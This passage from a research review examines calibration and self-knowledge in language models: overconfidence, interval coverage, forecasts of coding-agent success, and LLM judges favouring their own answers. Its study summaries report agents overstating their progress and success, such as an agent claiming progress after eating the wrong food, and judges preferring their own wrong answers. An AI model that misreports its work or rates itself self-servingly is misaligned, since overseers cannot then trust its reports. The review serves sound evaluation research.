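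The confidence figures in the table avoid this problem because they count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". By this measure GPT-5.2 is still clearly overconfident, but slightly less so than Qwen3-235B.

### How often do numerical ranges contain the answer?

Researchers test overprecision directly by asking for numerical ranges. Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. A typical question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer only has to be the right power of ten. The small commercial models they tested gave ranges that were meant to contain the answer 99% of the time, but on average contained it 65% of the time. The table compares this result with other tests of ranges, including one on people.

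| Test | Promised coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People estimating quiz scores (Moore and Healy) | 90.5% | 73.1% |
| 11 models forecasting quantities (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Small models estimating powers of ten (Epstein and colleagues) | 99% | 65% |
| Models estimating population statistics (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 9% to 44% |

The questions differ too much to rank the groups, but every group gave ranges that were too narrow. The best forecasting model fell 11 points short of its target, and people fell 17 points short.

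Epstein and colleagues hypothesize a "perception tunnel", in which a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but draws on only a random slice of it each time it answers. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a range covering 99% of that slice will contain the truth only about 64% of the time. This would explain why coverage on FermiEval hardly rose when the researchers asked for 95% or 99% instead of 90%. But coverage would also stay flat if the percentage in the prompt had no effect on the ranges the models gave.

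Another of their results suggests that GPT-4o-mini had more information about its uncertainty than its stated ranges showed. The researchers built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different numbers as the first token of its answer. When these ranges were meant to contain the correct answer 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, they contained it 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The model's stated ranges never contained it more than 64% of the time.

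Qin and Andriushchenko asked three larger models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for ranges that had an 80%, 90% or 95% chance of containing the true value. All three gave wider ranges for higher targets, but not wide enough, so the share that contained the true value fell further below the target as the target rose. Across all 11 models, ranges also tended to be wider when the model's central estimate was further from the truth, so width partly reflected difficulty. Models did worst on large quantities. Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

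### When does overconfidence shrink or reverse?

Models often underrate their answers to easy questions. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%.

Some models released in 2026 show the same underconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a simple quiz about charts. Claude Fable 5 got 97.1% right but stated 89.3% confidence on average, and Grok 4.6 got 94.1% right with 88.7% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated, with 97.1% right and 97.9% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and was overconfident, with 84.3% right and 97.8% confidence.

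The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Gemini also did much worse on one-step questions (67.6%) than on two-step ones (92.6%), which is odd and could reflect a problem with the format or the grading.

Sánchez also tested how well models find answers in a large folder of financial documents. On the hardest questions, which needed five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% when the relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones. According to Sánchez, the models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. If so, a model that is underconfident on an easy quiz won't necessarily be less confident when it makes mistakes on harder work.

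Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. The evidence comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some involved puzzles about physical objects or precise calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and lower scores are better.

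| Model | Correct answers | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst Brier score of the 15 models. Most of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and the high ones were often wrong.

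Because the Brier score also reflects discrimination, it could improve between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 even though the calibration error got slightly worse.

The best models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions: they stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. This may reflect how the questions were written, since a model can beat chance if one kiosk colour is more common than the others.

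The only human comparison was with a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as the two best models' scores. One person is too small a sample to generalize from, but the result suggests that the large human advantage over GPT-4o may not hold against newer models.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce overconfidence somewhat. On the life-expectancy task used by Michael and colleagues, five reasoning models were 54.2% accurate and stated 53.5% confidence on average, while six chat models were 52.8% accurate and stated 66.5% confidence on average. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, barely changed its confidence as the task became harder. However, the reasoning models were also generally larger and more capable, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

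Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within one model are more informative. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. When Qin and Andriushchenko raised the effort from low to high, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges that contained the true answer rose from 65% to 73%. For GPT-5.1, the share was 77% at low effort, 78% at medium and 76% at high. These results provide little evidence that reasoning harms calibration, but they suggest that more reasoning won't remove overconfidence.

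The wording of the prompt matters too. Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 68% of the time when the prompt didn't name a confidence level, and 75% of the time when it asked for 90% confidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67% and 74%. Naming a level helped, but both models still fell well short of 90%.

### Do models also overrate their character?

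Besides judging their answers, models can describe their own traits. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared how altruistic 24 models said they were with the choices they made. Each model described itself by rating 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7. After reversing the negatively worded items, the average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% by treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

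Andric measured behaviour with 17 two-option dilemmas, such as keeping $100 or donating it all, and relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. In 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating was more than 5 points higher than the share of altruistic choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B underrated itself, with a self-rating of 45% and altruistic choices 62% of the time.

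The two percentages behind the 12-point average gap measure different things, so the gap doesn't establish that the models overestimate their altruism. A model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7 hasn't predicted that it will make the altruistic choice in 77.5% of these dilemmas. The share of altruistic choices also depends on how much each one costs. If the dilemmas had involved donating $5 instead of $100, the same models might have chosen altruistically 90% of the time and appeared to underestimate themselves.

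The prompts also asked the models to advise a friend rather than choose for themselves. Andric did this to reduce evasive answers, but acknowledges that it changes what the test measures. One dilemma was whether to wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger. A model that recommends waiting may be giving sensible safety advice, but the scoring counts that answer as self-interested.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all 24 faced the same statements and dilemmas. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose more altruistically, but the correlation was only 0.36, and with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. Self-descriptions may therefore be a poor guide to which models give altruistic advice. To test whether models overestimate their altruism, researchers would need to show them the dilemmas, ask how often they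 expect to choose the altruistic option, and compare that number with their choices.

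## Can models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

A developer deciding whether to give a job to a coding agent would like to know how likely the agent is to succeed. This is harder to estimate than the chance that a finished answer is right, because the result depends on steps the agent hasn't taken yet. Estimates made during and after the work also matter, since they could help the developer decide when to step in and which results to check.

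### Training a model to predict what it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. To build the training data, they had each model answer every trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the model to predict about 67% for such a question. The estimate came from an extra output added to the network, not from text the model wrote.

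On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. They were less reliable on most other tasks unless the training had covered those tasks too:

| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
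| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration worsened more than discrimination did. A model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on the other tasks, and broader training made it overconfident on the word problems.

A model may achieve a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which are hard for it in particular. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which suggests a modest amount of self-knowledge.

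### Predictions before coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, reports three experiments on newer models. In the first, models predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and attempted the tasks separately. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The researchers switched off reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before making its prediction.

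Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the two better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Suvarna and colleagues found that some models overestimate their success much more than others on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks and by 15 on the harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

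### Why did sensible decisions earn so little?

In the second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each model went through 512 sequences of nine work contracts. A contract paid $1 for code that passed every test and cost $1 for code that failed, while declining it earned nothing. The model stated its chance of success together with its decision to accept or decline. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, which it could still see when making later decisions.

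Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve and half for tasks it couldn't. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining everything, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. In general,

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested made decisions consistent with their stated odds of success, but those odds were too high. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 85% chance of success on a typical contract, when its real chance is 50%. Accepting makes sense by its own estimate, but if it accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, it earns only 4 cents per contract.

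They checked the fit in two ways. First, for each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. Confidence and decisions were much more closely linked than in RiskEval, perhaps because the contract prompt presented declining as an ordinary option and asked for the odds and the decision on the same line.

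Second, they worked out what value each model would have to place on successive dollars for its thresholds to be rational. A model that is indifferent at a threshold of p satisfies

p × value of the dollar it could gain = (1 − p) × value of the dollar it could lose

A threshold of 80%, for example, implies that the dollar a model could gain is worth only a quarter as much to it as the dollar it could lose. Barkan and colleagues interpret high thresholds as risk aversion, but they could also have come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. The researchers also report that every model's calculated values rose with wealth, as rationality requires. But the equation produces that result for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so this second check adds little to the first.

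Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, learned to make money. By the fifth contract, Claude was accepting only about half the time, and its profits had risen. Its AUROC hadn't improved and its stated odds had fallen only a little. It earned more because it had started turning down the contracts it rated lowest, which were more often unsolvable. For example, if it had gone from accepting 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones to accepting 70% and 30%, its average profit would have risen from 4 cents to 20.

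The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning about nothing, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after eight contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average. The prompt told them that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so they may have improved partly because they were following that instruction.

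### Does seeing the finished code help?

In addition to the reviews of finished code described earlier, Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of success before and during the work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent made every estimate and could read files but not run the code.

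| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

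All three models were slightly worse at telling success from failure after the work than before it, even though by then they had seen the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and not just the problem. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude.

These differences are well within the margin of error. The 95% interval for Claude ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Seeing the patch didn't visibly improve the estimates, but the experiment doesn't establish that it made them worse.

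Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact internal name that would be hard to find. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

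The experiment's design may also have contributed. The reviewers could not run the code, as a human reviewer normally would. They also used the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, so they may have missed the same errors.

Finished work was more informative in experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, where the reviewing models saw full records of each attempt, including error messages and test output. On the easier benchmark, a random choice from Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task succeeded 42% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 65% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B could therefore rank its attempts to some extent, but it could still rate them far too highly. On one task, it predicted an 18% chance of success in advance, then judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

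### What did the bug-finding prompt change?

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different review prompt. They told the reviewer to search for edge cases, gaps and ways the code could fail before estimating the chance of success, rather than asking whether the patch was correct.

In one task, the agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the patch a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would omit the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points and reduced all three models' expected calibration error.

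When most patches fail, a uniform drop in the estimates improves calibration but, like the statistical rescaling described earlier, does nothing for discrimination. Discrimination improves only if estimates fall further for patches that fail than for patches that work. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the two drops separately:

| | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
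|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt produced an almost uniform drop, which improved calibration much less than rescaling did. For Gemini and Claude, the reviewers seem to have found real faults, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance (p = .18 and p = .09). The bug-finding reviews also took almost twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23, so some of the benefit might come from longer inspection rather than from the instruction to look for faults.

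*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) shows that recalibrating models' uncertainty scores on BigCodeBench greatly improved (lowered) their Brier scores, but their Brier skill scores stayed near zero. Brier skill scores measure improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the average success rate, so the recalibrated scores predicted success little better than that forecast.

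### Did the reviewers favour their own model's code?

A model that favours its own work when judging it would produce inflated estimates in this design. To test for such self-preference, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review 25 patches from each other's model as well as their own:

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
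| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so both reviewers may have recognized the better code, or both may have liked its style. Self-preference cannot explain why Gemini gave another model's patches a 91% chance of working. With only 25 patches in each group, though, the check could easily have missed a smaller bias toward a model's own patches.

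### Do agents become more or less confident as they work?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Discrimination therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting level as confidence on the tasks they failed caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

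Reasoning models did no better than the others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly reports that agents predicted their own scores about equally accurately regardless of how much they reasoned, but more accurately when they were given more information.

The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence seems to conflict with the results of Kaddour and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% as it worked. The averages for GPT and Gemini also fell, by 20 points each, which suggests that something about the experiment lowered all three. The conflict is therefore probably not mainly due to Opus 4.5 being a different model from those in the first study.

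One possible explanation is who made the estimate. In the first study, the agent doing the work assessed itself and could see its own plan. In the second, a separate agent read the record of another agent's unfinished work. The prompts differed too. Barkan and colleagues asked for the chance of success given the progress so far, and told agents that they were testing the accuracy of the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages the agent to look for problems.

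The observing agent may have given low estimates because the work was unfinished. Claude's average estimate supports this explanation, since it rose from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61% once the patch was complete. Average confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed tasks, so the decline was a poor guide to the outcome.

In a study of newer models, however, agents that assessed themselves also became less optimistic. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home. Each agent received a first-person view from a simulated body and a list of visible objects. Before each action, it reported which parts of the task it had completed and which it expected to have completed by the end. The researchers sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it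 was holding.

Most agents began by expecting almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts of the final result as they worked, but these were generally still too high when the task ended. Their reports of current progress became less accurate over time. Late in the tasks, all eight models overstated how much they had done by 11 to 22 percentage points. Early on, an agent can usually be right by reporting that it has completed nothing, but later it has to check each part to be accurate.

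These checks could be badly wrong. One agent, told to wash its face and eat some bread, ate an aubergine and reported progress with 96% confidence. When an agent wrongly reported progress and left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose on average, though by less than after real progress.

An agent can therefore lower its forecast of success while increasingly overrating what it has done so far. This might help explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident in the first study, where the prompt asked them to consider their progress. Researchers could test this by collecting estimates from both the working agent and an observer during the same tasks, using both prompts.

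### Can an agent learn to predict its own failure?

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to estimate their chance of success more accurately, using one of several calibration rewards. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave an estimate of its chance of eventually completing the task.

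During training, the agent attempted each task six times. Hathidara labelled every step of an attempt with its final outcome, Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure. A step with stated confidence c then earned

1 − (c − Y)²

This is the quadratic score from earlier, expressed as a reward instead of a penalty, so the agent earns the most on average by reporting its honest estimate. The training method, GRPO, compared rewards across the six attempts and reinforced outputs that scored above the group's average. The agent also earned rewards for completing the task and for stating its confidence in the required format.

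Some versions added a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), to keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. This slightly distorts the estimates. If the true chance of success is p, the combined reward is highest at c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4, which is 14% even when the agent has no chance of success. That may be why agents trained with this bonus still stated 16% on average, although only about 5% of their steps came from successful attempts. Two versions that instead rewarded spreading estimates around the group's average stated about 8%.

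With training, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the share of tasks completed stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that the agent usually fails, as its average stated confidence had been 48% before training.

Discrimination is harder to interpret because the step number alone predicts the outcome. Successful attempts tend to end earlier than failed ones. Suppose two attempts succeed after 10 steps each and eight fail after 50 steps each. Every step after the tenth then belongs to a failed attempt. A rule that ranks earlier steps above later ones would have an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about what the agent was doing.

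In the real data, this rule had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. It also beat every trained version. Studies that combine estimates from different steps can therefore overstate how well an agent predicts its success. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by comparing estimates made after the same number of tool calls.

Hathidara dealt with the problem by also looking at the first three steps alone, where the step number is useless. The next question was whether training helped the agent to recognize difficult tasks or failing attempts. To separate these, Hathidara compared average confidence between tasks, and then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task:

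| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| All steps compared together | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Step number alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training helped the agent predict earlier which tasks it would fail. In one check, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimates, made before it saw the result of any action, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70.

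Training with the calibration reward did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. In a second environment, TextWorld, this ability did improve in the first few steps. But an agent rewarded only for task success and correct formatting scored about as well, so the calibration reward may not have been responsible.

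The practical benefit of the training depends on how a developer uses the estimates. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it. But a developer who let the agent attempt only the more promising half of the tasks would have gained nothing, since about 36% of those attempts succeeded with or without the training.

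The untrained model also had useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On recorded attempts from ALFWorld, the uncertainty in its token probabilities predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence. Most of that advantage remained after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the numerical patterns that form inside the network as an agent chooses its actions. In tests on three small models using Bash, SQL and Python, these predictions were consistently better than those based on the models' outputs.

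## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

In a small check, Kaddour and colleagues found no clear sign that reviewers favoured their own model's code, but researchers have tested for this bias much more thoroughly in models that work as judges. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots, select training data and reward other models during training, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A judge that favours its own work could distort a ranking or pass its habits on to models it helps train.

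A judge may score answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 7, or choose the better of two. When it compares two answers, their order can affect the choice more than their content. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), the judges compared pairs of news article summaries. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers therefore usually ask in both orders and average the results, or count a reversal as a tie.

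### Why a preference for one's own answers may be justified

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70% of the time. This alone doesn't show bias, because its answers may be better. If independent judgments favour its answers on 60 of the questions, the result might look like this:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
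|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| The other answer is better | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge picked its own answer on 16 questions where it wasn't better and failed to pick it on 6 where it was, so it overrated itself by 10 points. If its answers had been better on 75 questions, the same 70% win rate it gave itself would have been too low.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call this difference the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

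DBG = share of its own answers the judge prefers − share the reference prefers

The judge in the example has a DBG score of 70% − 60% = 10 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as their reference. The correction can reverse a conclusion about whether a model favours itself. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, and the reference preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Without the reference, the comparison with Llama would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in the same pairs only 50.0% of the time.

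The DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the judge's chance of picking its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias and σ converts any number into a probability. A bias that raises this chance from 60% to 70% would raise a 95% chance only to 96.7%. A model that nearly always beats its opponent can therefore be as biased as a model with a much higher DBG score.

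### What happens when the reference is wrong?

If the three reference models all tend to favour long answers, and the judge writes long answers, the reference will overrate them too and hide part of the judge's bias. Random errors pull the share of questions on which the reference picks the judge's answers towards 50%. Suppose a model's answers are better on 90% of questions and the reference is wrong on a random 20%. The reference will pick the model's answers on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions, so even if the model judges perfectly, it will seem to overrate itself by 16 points.

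Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their reference with human judgments of 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model got 66% of the wins under the reference and 63% under the human judgments. The two sets of judgments matched on only 74 of the pairs, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out in the totals. The disagreements might not cancel out for a different pair of models.

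Random errors by the judge also distort the score. A judge that picks at random gives itself 50% of the wins, so if it deserves 10%, it gets a DBG score of 40 points without favouring anyone. This probably explains the highest score in a test of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, where the 0.5B version scored 41.7 points and the 14B version 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and found that the 0.5B model chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was the worse of the two. It chose other models' worse answers just as often, as a judge picking at random would.

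### Four explanations

A judge might pick its own answer too often for several reasons, which predict different results:

| Explanation | Why the judge picks its own answer | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | The answer is better | Independent judgments agree |
| Shared errors | The judge misunderstands the question in the same way as when it answered | It also accepts other models' wrong answers |
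| Familiar style | The judge favours text that it finds easy to predict | It also favours text from closely related models |
| Recognition | The judge identifies the text as its own | Telling it who wrote the text changes its verdict |

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own work because they recognize it. They asked each model which of two summaries it had written, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

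Recognition might cause the preference, but the training could also have changed both. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the training made the models more decisive in general, which would strengthen an existing preference. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. They see this as evidence against simpler explanations, but it would also fit if many kinds of training change both measures together.

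They didn't measure the quality of the summaries. As indirect evidence of unjustified preference, they point out that when two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries added up to more than 100%. This is the test of summed odds described earlier, and random error can produce the same result. For example, if one model deserves 90% of the wins and judges accurately, while its weaker opponent picks at random, their rates will add up to 140%.

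### Are the judge's answers really better?

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to measure quality directly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 judges maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems were also better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths solution and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

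But when Qwen's solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On factual questions the figure was 73%. Stronger models generally chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did, most clearly in maths and factual knowledge. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe this as overconfidence.

The 97% and the 86% can both be true because a strong model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. It prefers its own answer on 94 of those 95, and on 4 of the 5 it gets wrong. Its preference is justified in 94 of 98 cases, or 96%, yet it misses 80% of its own mistakes. Its judgments are useful on average, but a developer who wants to catch its errors needs a different judge.

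### Would the judge accept anyone's mistake?

A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognize a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and keeping the better answer. If the judge chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer, it isn't favouring itself.

In the example above, the judge picked its own answer on 16 of the 40 questions where the other answer was better. If it also picked inferior answers from other models on 14 of those questions, only 2 of those 16 choices would need another explanation. If it picked them on 16, the DBG score would still be 10 points, but there would be no sign of self-preference.

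Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. They attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured in those studies to the judges' difficulty in evaluating the answers. In 44% of the experiments, the judges either showed no preference between their own inferior answers and other models' answers, or preferred the other models' answers.

This average conceals large differences between models:

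| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Difference from other models' inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |

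More than a third of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent self-preference in maths remained after the control, although only 20 of its wrong answers could be tested. Several other large models also kept a clear preference for their own wrong answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues' concern therefore still applies to some strong judges, while much of the bias reported in weaker ones seems to be poor judgment.

The results for GPT-4 also cast doubt on the study by Panickssery and colleagues. On the same kind of news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. The comparison isn't perfect, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and it may have made mistakes.

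### Do judges prefer familiar text?

If judges prefer familiar text, they should also favour models from their own family, which have similar training. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models. Each judge compared answers from all four families, but none of its own. A family that won half of its comparisons received 50% support.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge in the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
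|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

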